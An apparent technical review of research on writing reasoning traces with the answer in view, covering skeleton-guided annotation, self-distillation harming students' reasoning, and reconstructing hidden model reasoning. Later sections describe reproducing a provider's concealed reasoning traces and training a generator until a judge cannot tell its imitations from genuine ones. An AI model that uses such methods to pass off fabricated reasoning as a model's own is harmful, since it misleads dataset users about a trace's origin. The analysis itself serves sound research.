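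A simpler explanation is that the trace has become vague, which would widen the entropy gap even if the annotator wasn't monitoring anything. A trace that withholds its conclusions gives less information to a reader who doesn't have the answer. For example, "That many larger packs would hold half the pens" is easy to predict for someone who knows the number and hard for someone who doesn't.

### Planning the steps without their results

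The alternative that Peng and colleagues propose, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, gives the annotator something to follow instead of something to avoid. It has two stages:

1. The annotator reads the question and the response and writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 numbered lines. Each line has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of an operation without its result. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed, but "calculate 0.5" isn't.
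2. The annotator writes the full trace, one paragraph for each line of the skeleton. It can still see the response.

For the pen problem, a good skeleton might be "find how many pens five small packs hold", "find the shortfall" and "divide by what each swap adds". An annotator that followed it would produce the argument about swaps. But "try a number of large packs" and "check the total" would also be an acceptable skeleton, because it contains no result. An annotator that sees the response in the second stage can then turn it into "Try 2 packs of 6" again.

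Peng and colleagues prove a limit on what the skeleton itself can give away. Choosing among eight tags conveys at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so for a skeleton $s$ with $n$ lines,

$$I(y; s \mid x) \le 3n + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i,$$

where $I(y; s \mid x)$ is the information that the skeleton carries about the response and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever leaks through the description in line $i$. The tags of a ten-line skeleton can thus convey up to 30 bits. That is little compared with a response of several hundred words, but the answer to the pen problem takes only 2 bits. The limit offers no protection where the answer is short.

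It also doesn't cover the second stage, as the paper acknowledges. Peng and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to hide the response in that stage and have the annotator write from the question and skeleton alone. They kept the question the same, swapped the visible response for a different one, and measured how much the trace changed. On a scale of word differences, plain traces changed by 0.812 and skeleton traces by 0.799. On a measure restricted to content words, the figures were 0.903 and 0.856. Two traces for the same response would also differ, so the absolute values are hard to interpret, but the skeleton only slightly reduced how much the trace changed with the response.

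The improvement on the three measures is clearer. Peng and colleagues plotted each trace by its entropy gap and answer predictability, and used artificial cases, such as the response itself serving as the trace, to help mark out four zones. Traces for which both scores are low fall in the "Reason" zone. The skeleton raised their share from 38.0% to 54.8%. The label means only that a trace resembles unaided traces on these two scores, and it is sensitive to how the scores are defined. Under the earlier definitions in the preprint, the share rose from 12.7% to 51.2%.

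A change can also improve one measure while worsening another. In one variant, the researchers told the annotator to follow the skeleton more closely and develop each paragraph in concrete terms. The scaled entropy gap fell from 33.3 to 27.8, while the predictability score rose from 40.8 to 44.1.

A distilled version of the method trains the annotator to write skeletons reliably:

1. Qwen3-Max writes reasoning for a set of questions and responses.
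2. Qwen3-235B, another large model, cuts this reasoning into steps, tags each step and describes it without its result.
3. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-235B on two tasks: writing the skeleton from the question and response, and writing the trace from the question, response and skeleton.
4. The fine-tuned model writes 100,000 new traces, and the students train on those.

Both training tasks include the response, so this version makes the annotator better at following the format but doesn't teach it to work without the answer. The annotator also learns from Qwen3-Max's reasoning, which the other annotators in the comparison didn't. The undistilled skeleton is therefore the fairer test of the idea.

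### What the students learned

Peng and colleagues trained four student models on traces of each kind, using 100,000 questions from LMArena. The results for Qwen3-8B are below. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest. The Arena-Hard scores come from a newer version of the test than the one used for ThinkPatterns-21k.

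| Training traces | Arena-Hard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain answer-guided | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Suppression with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton students did best throughout. Suppression slightly raised Arena-Hard scores and lowered MultiChallenge scores by up to 5 points in all four students.

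On Arena-Hard, the ranking of the four prompting methods exactly matches answer predictability, with less predictable answers going with better students. On MultiChallenge, the ranking matches the entropy gap instead. Both patterns hold for every student. But there are only four methods to compare, and the measured traces came from a 4-billion-parameter annotator, while the students learned from the traces of a 235-billion-parameter one. The results give some support to the idea that answer dependence harms students, but they don't settle which kind of dependence does so.

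The skeleton prompt is also much longer than the plain one and asks for many other things, including checks, caveats and a conclusion that develops gradually. One experiment comes closer to isolating the skeleton's effect. When the annotator wrote the skeleton's lines between stretches of reasoning instead of in advance, the distilled method's Arena-Hard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, barely above the score for the plain traces. The benefit therefore seems to come from planning ahead.

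In a separate Arena-Hard test, plain answer-guided traces gave a score of 44.0, forward traces 45.2 and skeleton traces 48.2. Forward traces don't depend on the answer, but their 1.2-point lead over plain answer-guided traces is within the noise for a test of 750 questions. Skeleton traces did better than forward ones even though their annotator saw the response at both stages, so their advantage can't come only from reducing answer dependence. Perhaps planning improves a trace whether or not the annotator has seen the answer, in which case forward traces with a skeleton would be better still.

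The most worrying result is Qwen3-8B's fall from 70.0 to 33.3 on AIME 2025 after training on plain answer-guided traces. The visible answers may not be the cause. Peng and colleagues point out that the training data contained little mathematics of that difficulty, and a model can lose a skill when developers fine-tune it on something else. Short traces are another possible cause. Traces in the measurement experiment averaged around 350 tokens, and if the training traces were similar, the student may have learned to stop reasoning long before it had solved a contest problem.

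Training a student on forward traces for the same questions would separate these causes. If the traces were the same length and the student's score also fell to about 33, seeing the answers would not explain the drop. Training a second pair of students on mathematics problems, one with answer-guided traces and one with forward traces, would show whether seeing the answers does harm when the subject matter fits the test. The existing comparison with forward traces covered only Arena-Hard, so the question remains open for AIME.

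In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to explain solutions it could see, then used its explanations of about 17,000 maths and coding problems as traces. Training on these traces raised a 7B student's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 23.3%, and a 32B student's from 26.7% to 66.7%. Students trained on traces that much larger models wrote and other software cleaned up scored 20.0% and 63.3%, each one problem fewer.

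Answer-guided traces can therefore teach contest mathematics. The two results are compatible because these students were older models with little training in long reasoning, whereas Qwen3-8B was already good at it and so had more ability that fine-tuning could damage. Cetin and colleagues had also trained their annotator to write steps that a student could have reached from the question.

### When a predictable answer is a good sign

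Answer predictability is nearly the same quantity that REER, the search method for writing traces, tries to increase. Since perplexity is $2^{-\ell}$, the formula above can be rewritten as

$$A_{\text{prob}} = 1 - \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, c)}{\log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}.$$

For a given question and response, the denominator of the predictability score is fixed, so the trace with the lowest perplexity also has the highest predictability score, as long as the same model is used for both. Wang and colleagues would keep this trace, while Peng and colleagues would regard it as the most suspect.

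The invented story about the hero who hands back the crown shows why both have a point. If the ending has a perplexity of 10 without any trace, the empty draft scores 0, the draft that gives the hero a reason scores 70%, and the draft that quotes the ending scores 98%. A developer who selects for either high or low scores will pass over the draft with the reason, because the quotation scores higher and the empty draft scores lower.

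Wang and colleagues consider a plan good if it explains a good text, meaning that the text follows naturally from it. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning should make the answer easier to predict, but they worry that a trace that makes it unusually easy to predict may contain the response in compressed form. In each project, student models did better with the kind of trace the researchers favoured, but neither experiment isolated the effect of predictability.

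Both experiments use open-ended responses, which contain a lot of detail that a trace can leak. In a problem with one right answer, a complete derivation removes all the surprisal, so a low score would mean that the trace had failed. Even for open-ended questions, a trace can score low because it leads to a different response. This presumably helps explain why traces written without the answer removed only about 0.3% of the surprisal in Peng and colleagues' data.

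A trace could score well by drifting away from the original response, so Peng and colleagues had a model judge whether each trace still aimed at the same kind of response. It accepted 99.6% of plain traces and 98.9% of skeleton traces, so drift doesn't explain the skeleton's lower scores. They also rated how well each trace stands on its own as a derivation. In one published example, the skeleton trace got 5 out of 5 and the plain one got 3. The plain trace included the remark that its thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response", which a student model won't have available.

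The point at which the answer becomes predictable may be more informative than the final score. In the pen problem, "Try 2" makes the answer predictable at the second token, whereas the argument about swaps doesn't do so until the division near the end. Peng and colleagues also measured this, and found that a tenth of the way through, skeleton traces had made the response more predictable by 0.035 bits per token and plain traces by 0.018. By the end, the gains were 0.111 for skeleton traces and 0.141 for plain ones. In an essay or a piece of advice, an early rise in predictability may only mean that the trace begins with a plan, though in the pen problem it would be a bad sign.

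Cetin and colleagues combine the two views in one reward for their annotator. It goes up when the trace makes the solution more probable for a student. It goes down when the annotator's next-token predictions, made with the solution in view, diverge from the student's, made with only the question and the trace so far. In simplified form,

$$r = \log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, c) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{annotator}}(c \mid x, y)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(c \mid x)\big),$$

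where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A trace that repeats the solution does well on the first term and badly on the second, because the student would not have expected those words.

The full reward penalizes the largest divergence at any single token as well as the average. This would catch the 2 in "Try 2". The annotator gives that token a probability of 1 and the student gives it one in four, so the divergence there is 2 bits however long the trace is. But the student would also give a low probability to an idea it needed and lacked, such as replacing small packs with large ones. The reward penalizes that step too, so the step is worth keeping only if it raises the solution's probability enough to outweigh the penalty.

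## Why correct traces can make a student worse

The cause of Qwen3-8B's collapse on AIME 2025 remained unclear, partly because its training data contained little hard mathematics. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall of similar size in a student trained on correct solutions to maths problems, so an unsuitable subject can't be the whole explanation. As a control, which the earlier experiment lacked, Kim and colleagues trained a second student on traces that the model wrote without seeing the solutions, and it lost very little. They argue that a model expresses less doubt when it can see the solution, and that a student needs this doubt when it reasons alone.

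### One model in two roles

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. The teacher receives the problem and its solution, while the student receives only the problem, so the teacher's only advantage is having the solution.

There are two ways to train the student. In the simpler one, the teacher writes whole traces and the student learns from them, which is ordinary answer-guided generation. In the other, called on-policy self-distillation, the student writes its own attempt $c$, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's at each token of that attempt:

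$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s, c_{<t})\big),$$

where $s$ is the solution and the teacher's prediction, on the right, counts as fixed. Suppose the student writes "Wait" at a point where the teacher, having seen the solution, would simply carry on. Training then makes "Wait" less likely at that point.

### Four views of the solution

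Kim and colleagues chose 100 maths problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, solved in 12.5% to 50% of its attempts. They had the model answer the problems under four conditions and counted ten words that often signal doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below is the average count of these words divided by the average response length.

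| What the model sees besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Full solution, with its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Solution without its thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response regenerated from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |

When the model saw the full solution, its traces were 7 times shorter and had 21 times fewer doubt words. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model receives about the correct response. But all three kinds of help include the final answer. In the third condition, where the traces kept most of their doubt words, the model saw only a write-up of about 640 tokens, with no detailed thinking to copy. Having that thinking to copy seems to have mattered more than knowing the final answer.

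The third condition is also the closest to annotating an ordinary dataset, which has responses but no thinking. The model kept 88% of its doubt words there. However, it missed the correct answer 22% of the time even with that answer in its prompt, so it was probably still solving many of the problems itself, as it was prompted to do. For ThinkPatterns-21k, GPT-4o was instead prompted to steer towards the given answer, and it did not have this model's habit of reasoning at length. Seeing a response therefore doesn't necessarily remove doubt, but an annotator with different instructions may keep less of it.

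### Two sets of 800 correct traces

Kim and colleagues tested whether the change in style matters by fine-tuning the same 7B model on two sets of 800 correct traces. The model had written one set unaided, at about 12,000 tokens per trace, and the other after being shown the full solution and its thinking, at about 2,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, on AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and on MATH-500 (a set of 500 problems).

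| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Written unaided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

An answer filter would accept every trace in both sets, but training on the second set lowered the student's score by more than 25 points on every test, including tests where it had scored close to full marks.

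One published pair of traces shows the difference. The problem asks how many ways 8 rooks can stand on a 9 × 9 board, all on one colour, without attacking each other. The key is that the squares of each colour split into two separate blocks. The unaided trace starts with a general counting formula that "might get complicated", goes through other ideas, and then works out the blocks from the pattern of rows and columns. The guided trace also opens with "Hmm", but soon states the blocks and goes on to the arithmetic. Both arrive at 40,320, but only the unaided trace shows how a solver gets from a poor idea to a good one.

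The pen problem is a smaller example of this. A trace is likely to end after the words "So there are 3 packs of 6". If the next word is "Wait" instead, a check becomes likely, and it would show that the five packs hold 26 pens. An annotator that knows the answer is 2 has no reason to write 3, so its traces never show a wrong guess being corrected. A student can learn from them only how to continue when its first idea is right.

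Measurements of uncertainty fit this account. In unaided traces, the 7B model's uncertainty about the next token was about 3.5 times higher at doubt words than on average. These words therefore tend to occur where the model could continue in several ways, unlike the requested "No, no" in the safari monologue.

### When the teacher scores the student's attempts

On-policy self-distillation did similar damage. Kim and colleagues compared two methods on about 14,000 maths problems. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewards an attempt if its final answer is right. SDPO, a form of self-distillation, trains the student on the teacher's prediction at every token. With GRPO, the 7B model rose from 54.7 to 56.0 on AIME 2024 and used slightly more doubt words. With SDPO, it lost about 40% of its starting score when the teacher saw the full solution. It lost less when the teacher saw the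 solution without its thinking, but still ended below its starting score.

The relative drop in AIME 2024 score was 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B, both in thinking mode. GRPO also made Qwen3-8B use fewer doubt words, with little effect on its scores, so some of that model's doubt was unnecessary. SDPO reduced doubt words more than GRPO did. Because the ten words might miss other expressions of doubt, the researchers had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty in the 7B model's responses. The average per response was 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

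In one AIME problem, the solver fills a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The SDPO student found that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and the digits in the top row must add up to 8, but it left the second condition out of its count and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It then checked the example given in the problem, which satisfies both conditions and so couldn't reveal the mistake. A grid with zeros above nines would have revealed it, since its columns add up to only 27. The GRPO student kept the condition, tested several grids and got the correct answer, 45. This is a single chosen example, but it shows that a trace can still contain what looks like a check after training without testing the doubtful step.

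### Doubt or length

The harmful traces were about a sixth as long as the harmless ones. The student may simply have learned to stop after 2,000 tokens on problems where it used to need 13,000.

Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly by penalising the ten words during GRPO. In this kind of training, each token has an advantage $A_t$, which is positive when training should make the token more likely. For doubt words, they replaced it with

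$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t, -0.5),$$

so that training discouraged these words even in attempts that reached the right answer. The model's scores fell, though less than under SDPO. No teacher with a solution was involved, so the model can't have declined by imitating one.

The test doesn't rule out length as a cause, because the responses also became shorter. The penalty also discouraged useful steps in correct attempts, such as "let me check". A comparison run that penalised ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would have shown how much harm comes from the penalty itself. The result supports the narrower claim that discouraging these words is enough to make the model worse. Shorter responses may contribute to the decline, since a second attempt that starts with "Wait" can add hundreds of tokens.

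Fine-tuning students on two other training sets, which Kim and colleagues did not do, would help separate the explanations. One set would contain short traces, about 2,000 tokens long, that the model wrote without seeing the solution. The other would contain the long traces from the third condition, which express a lot of doubt even though the model could see the answer.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence against a simple version of the length explanation, that training on short attempts is harmful in itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers, capping all training attempts at 4,096 tokens. The student averaged 37.2% over three contests before training. With Qwen3-8B as a teacher that saw only the problem, the average rose to 39.2%. It fell to 35.0% when the same teacher also saw the solution,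 and to 30.8% when the teacher was a copy of the student that saw the solution. The teachers that saw the solution also made the student's later responses shorter, so the loss may still come about through length. In tests of larger models, training with a teacher that saw the solution did no harm when responses were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The losses appeared at limits of 32,000 and above, where these models normally benefit from thinking longer.

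Words like "wait" may also matter less than the search around them. Li and colleagues' student model performed only slightly worse when they deleted every sentence containing such a word from its training traces. The traces still contained failed attempts and their replacements, which an annotator following a known solution never writes.

### Asking for doubt in the prompt

If the student needs to see doubt, a developer might try asking for it in the prompt. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues describe a prompt that shows the model the full solution but tells it to solve the problem from scratch, skip no steps and "include as much uncertainty or ambiguity" as possible. The traces grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, and the doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per trace. That is about 10 doubt words per 1,000 tokens, nearly three-quarters of the unaided rate, but the traces were still less than a quarter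 of the unaided length, so the prompt restored much of the tone of doubt but little of the search.

The researchers then used this prompt for the teacher in on-policy training. The student did slightly better on AIME 2024 than when the teacher had the ordinary prompt, but most of the decline remained.

This is the closest available test of whether staged hesitation can replace real search, and for hard mathematics it apparently can't. The teacher scored the student's attempts instead of writing traces for it, so the result is only indirect evidence about datasets like ThinkPatterns-21k. It is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that requested phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" helped a student write fiction, where a second idea needn't correct the first.

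### Where the harm is absent

Earlier work on SDPO reported higher accuracy with shorter answers in chemistry and coding. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set contains only six main types of question, and that the coding set has only 131 problems, used for both training and testing. Their own maths set is far more varied, and they tested on different problems from those used in training. To see whether variety matters, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 maths questions. With up to 128 questions, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, scores fell most for the students trained on the fewest questions.

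The gains in chemistry and coding also look narrower after a second test. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, trained Qwen3-8B on half of the coding problems and tested it on the other half. SDPO lowered its score on the unseen problems by 2.5 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7. Training on chemistry with SDPO raised the chemistry score from 41.3 to 77.7, which beat GRPO's 68.9. But it lowered the average score across biology, physics, materials science and tool use by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised that average by 1.6. A developer who needs a model for one repetitive task might accept that loss.

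Students that don't already reason at length are harmed less. With thinking off, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on AMC 2023 from 67% to 73% and halved the length of its responses, though its score on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%. When Kaur and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with thinking on, its average went from 59.1% to 59.0% after training with thinking off, and to 53.2% after training with thinking on. Cetin and colleagues' students, which gained from answer-guided traces, also fit this pattern.

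In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model first learns to revise its own wrong answers, using expressions of doubt such as "Wait, this is wrong". A second stage of self-distillation makes these phrases rarer and the responses shorter, while accuracy keeps improving. When Kaur and colleagues tried a similar procedure, the second stage helped a model without a thinking habit and harmed one with it.

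### Disputes over the cause

Later experiments show that the number of doubt words is an unreliable guide to what has gone wrong, because it can return to normal while accuracy stays low. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that devised the skeleton method, reports how many times the same ten words appeared per 1,000 tokens. On-policy self-distillation lowered Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 10.3 to 7.9 and its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 38.1% to 33.9%. The researchers then switched off the teacher's influence on the half of the tokens where the student was least certain. The rate recovered to 10.7, but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. Their explanation is that switching it off also removed the teacher's useful corrections.

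Doubt words can become more common as a model gets worse. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by ordinary on-policy self-distillation. The model's average score on four contests fell from 46.8% to 42.4%, while its responses grew longer and its doubt words rose from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to as many as 23. At the end of training, wrong responses had 20.3 doubt words per 1,000 tokens and right ones had 16.4.

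In *Purified OPSD*, Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the 7B model that Kim and colleagues used. "Wait" rose from about 34,000 occurrences to 83,000 in its test responses, while other doubt words declined, which looks more like repetition than reflection. In Qwen3-8B, nearly all doubt words became rarer. The training data and method differed from Kim and colleagues', which may explain why the same model changed in opposite directions in the two studies.

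Shen and colleagues blame memorisation of the solution. They compared the ordinary teacher with one that saw the solution but not the question, and found that both pushed the student in much the same direction. On this view, the student learns fragments of particular solutions, and the change in its doubt words is a side effect. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a related cause. Text written from a reference answer contains many tokens to which the unaided model assigns low probability. On harder problems, there are more of these tokens and the student's performance drops more. This resembles the mismatch that Peng and Chen's team tried to measure with the entropy gap.

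Kaur and colleagues keep more of the original explanation but broaden it to cover forks, the points in a trace where several continuations are plausible. When a thinking model could see the full solution, the share of forks in its responses fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. Some forks occur at words like "maybe", but many occur at ordinary words or symbols, which a count of doubt words would miss. Kaur and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish that the drop in forks caused the loss of accuracy.

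A more basic challenge is that the teacher may not be using the solution much. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that this was not a hint. The students were trained with thinking turned off, a setting in which self-distillation usually helps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

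| What the teacher sees | Qwen3-4B, 2024 | Qwen3-4B, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, 2024 | Qwen3-8B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 21.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| This problem's solution | 30.8 | 23.1 | 45.0 | 32.2 |
| Another problem's solution | 31.5 | 30.6 | 55.8 | 42.9 |

The irrelevant solution worked at least as well in every column. For Qwen3-4B, a single algebra example, repeated throughout training, gave 35.8% on AIME 2024, and the same example with an error gave 36.0%. But the context had to resemble real mathematical work. A solution to 1 + 1 lowered the score to 5.2%, and physics solutions lowered it to 18.7%. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from how a worked example changes the teacher's style of prediction. Adhinarta and colleagues likewise found that including the solution barely changed a thinking teacher's predictions.

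These results mainly concern the gains from self-distillation, but one is relevant to the harm. When the teacher was given the solution to a different problem, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 49.9% to 55.4% after 100 training steps, then dropped to 51.4% after 400. The teacher had never seen the answers to the student's problems, so the drop can't be explained by confidence the teacher gained from those answers. Ichihara and colleagues trained only one model per condition, though, and this student never fell below its starting score. Kim and colleagues' student lost more than half its score on the same contest after fine-tuning on whole traces that the model had written while following a solution. None of the later experiments repeated that test.

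## Written traces compared with real ones

Kim and colleagues compared two sets of traces by the same model, one written when it was given the solution and one when it was not. Other experiments compare a written trace with the original it replaces. DeepSeek and some other developers publish their models' thinking in full, so a researcher can have another model write a substitute trace from only the question and response. The researcher can then measure how closely the substitute resembles the original, or train one student model on originals and another on substitutes and see which does better.

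### How much of the wording comes back

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov ran this test on DeepSeek-R1 in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write the substitute traces, first with prompting alone and then after fine-tuning it on genuine traces from either R1 or a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. In half of the conditions, they also gave Qwen a short summary of R1's reasoning, like those that commercial providers return.

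One of their measures is token overlap. Precision, $P$, is the share of the written trace's tokens that also occur in the original, and recall, $R$, is the share of the original's tokens that also occur in the written trace. The score combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

which is high only if both are high. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 100. R1's own traces averaged 6,131 tokens.

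| Writer | Tokens, no summary | Overlap, no summary | Tokens, with summary | Overlap, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 1,040 | 37.6 | 979 | 35.4 |
| Trained on the weaker model's traces | 5,434 | 49.0 | 4,972 | 52.8 |
| Trained on R1's traces | 6,021 | 57.1 | 5,767 | 64.4 |

The prompted model wrote about a sixth as much as R1, although its prompt allowed for thousands of tokens. Chae and colleagues also got short traces from GPT-4o, and the ThinkPatterns-21k traces, also produced by prompting alone, are not much longer. Fine-tuning on real traces corrected the length.

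A match in average length is weak evidence of a match in reasoning, because length depends heavily on a model's habits. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compared R1 with gpt-oss-120b on 242,000 maths problems that both had answered correctly, and R1's output was 4.4 times as long on average. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that R1 may also solve a problem briefly on one run and struggle with it at length on another. A writer trained on R1's traces can learn how long they usually are without learning how R1 reasoned about a particular question.

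Zhang and colleagues don't report how much two genuine R1 traces for the same question overlap, which makes their overlap scores hard to interpret. A written trace that scored 57 would be about as close to the original as a second R1 trace if two genuine traces typically scored 60, but it would be a poor imitation if they typically scored 85. The paper also doesn't report the overlap between R1's traces for different questions, which would show how much of the score comes from common words.

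The pen problem shows that word overlap can be a poor measure of whether two traces use the same reasoning. The trace about swaps and the trace that opens with "Try 2 packs of 6" have a whole-word overlap score of 38, about the same as the prompted model's traces, but the first works out the number of large packs while the second assumes it. Half of the 14 words they share come from the last sentence, which is identical in both. The equation $20 + 2s = 24$ expresses the same argument as the trace about swaps but shares only the numbers 20 and 24 with it.

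*Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) provides part of a baseline. When a 7B model trained on R1's traces wrote two traces for the same contest problem, over 90% of the neighbouring token pairs in them occurred at least twice. That suggests a lot of stock phrasing, but the count includes pairs that recur within a single trace, so it isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' scores.

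### Training students on each version

Zhang and colleagues regard student performance as the more important test. They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on R1's answers paired with different traces. JEEBench has physics, chemistry and maths problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The written traces in this table come from writers that saw no summary.

| Training data | MATH500, Qwen | Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | Llama |
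|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 |
| Written, writer trained on the weaker model | 66.4 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 16.3 | 26.2 | 9.2 |
| Written, writer trained on R1 | 74.1 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 25.2 | 29.1 | 8.6 |
| R1's original traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

Students trained on the better writer's traces outscored those trained on the originals in three of the six columns, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Two of those wins were on MATH500 and could be noise, since the test has 500 problems and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. MATH500 is also a poor test of the Qwen student, which scored 71.2 before any training. The largest difference was on JEEBench, where Qwen scored 10.5 points higher with the original traces. Giving the writer a summary raised Qwen's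 JEEBench score to 37.1, still well below the 43.7 it reached with the originals.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wins to the backtracking and dead ends in R1's traces, which they consider noise for a student, whereas a writer that knows the answer produces "clean forward reasoning". But they didn't count the dead ends in either set, and the better writer's traces were only 2% shorter than R1's. One of their published examples of a written trace also contains backtracking. The problem is to find how many soldiers to add to a platoon so that it divides evenly into groups of 7 and groups of 12, when each division currently leaves 2 over. The writer trained on the weaker model calculates 84 − 86 = −2 for one platoon size, stops with "But wait", and then finds the right method. The explanation is also in tension with Kim and colleagues' evidence that removing doubt from traces can harm a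 student.

The writer may instead have expressed R1's kind of reasoning in words that are easier for a 7B model to learn. The Qwen student started from the same model as the writer, which would help it, but the Llama student gained at least as much from the written traces. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

### A judge that prefers the imitation

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher who was not part of the team behind REER, tried to make written traces indistinguishable from genuine ones. Wang trained a generator to restore the missing traces in 10,000 conversations by Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the same family as the student, and a critic to tell genuine Qwen traces from the generator's. The two models were then trained against each other for five rounds. When the critic recognised a written trace as an imitation, the generator was trained to prefer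 the genuine one, and when the critic mistook a written trace for a genuine one, that trace was added to the critic's training data.

A third model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, served as the judge and estimated the probability that each trace was genuine. The averages were:

| Traces | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.66 |
| Written, before training against the critic | 0.54 |
| Written, after five rounds | 0.68 |
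| Written, best of four according to the critic | 0.82 |

A judge that could recognise a trace's origin would score genuine traces near 1 and written ones near 0. This judge gave even the genuine traces intermediate scores, and it scored the traces selected by the critic higher. The critic had four attempts to choose from and evidently picked traces with the features that the judge associates with Qwen, while each genuine trace was whatever Qwen had written. A high score therefore shows that a trace has features the judge treats as typical of Qwen, but it is no evidence that Qwen wrote it.

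The comparison between 0.66 and 0.68 also slightly favours the generator, because Wang ended training when the judge's score stopped improving. Using a different judge for the final evaluation would have avoided this.

The traces could be told apart, even though the judge failed to do so. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator, and within a few hundred training steps it separated genuine traces from written ones well, including in pairs it had not trained on. Wang rejected it because it relied on shortcuts that gave the generator nothing useful to learn. So a detector trained on a particular generator's output may detect differences that a general judge misses, though a developer who downloads a dataset usually has no such examples to train on.

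A reader who spot-checks a dataset is in the same position as the judge. The traces may look like a strong model's thinking because they are, or because somebody trained a generator to imitate it, so documentation is better evidence of their origin than style. According to the card for *fable sft combined v2*, a public dataset of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, another group added the readable reasoning afterwards in all 4,659 rows that contain thinking. Without that note, a user might easily mistake the text inside the think tags for Claude's own.

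### Better coding, compared with what?

Wang then tested whether the written traces were useful, using 5,000 examples from Fable 5's work as a coding agent. One student, fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, learned from the traces that came with the data. A second learned from the same questions and answers, but with the generator's traces. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each saved checkpoint on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which both test short programs.

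| Training step | HumanEval+, supplied traces | HumanEval+, written traces | MBPP+, supplied traces | MBPP+, written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
| 600 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
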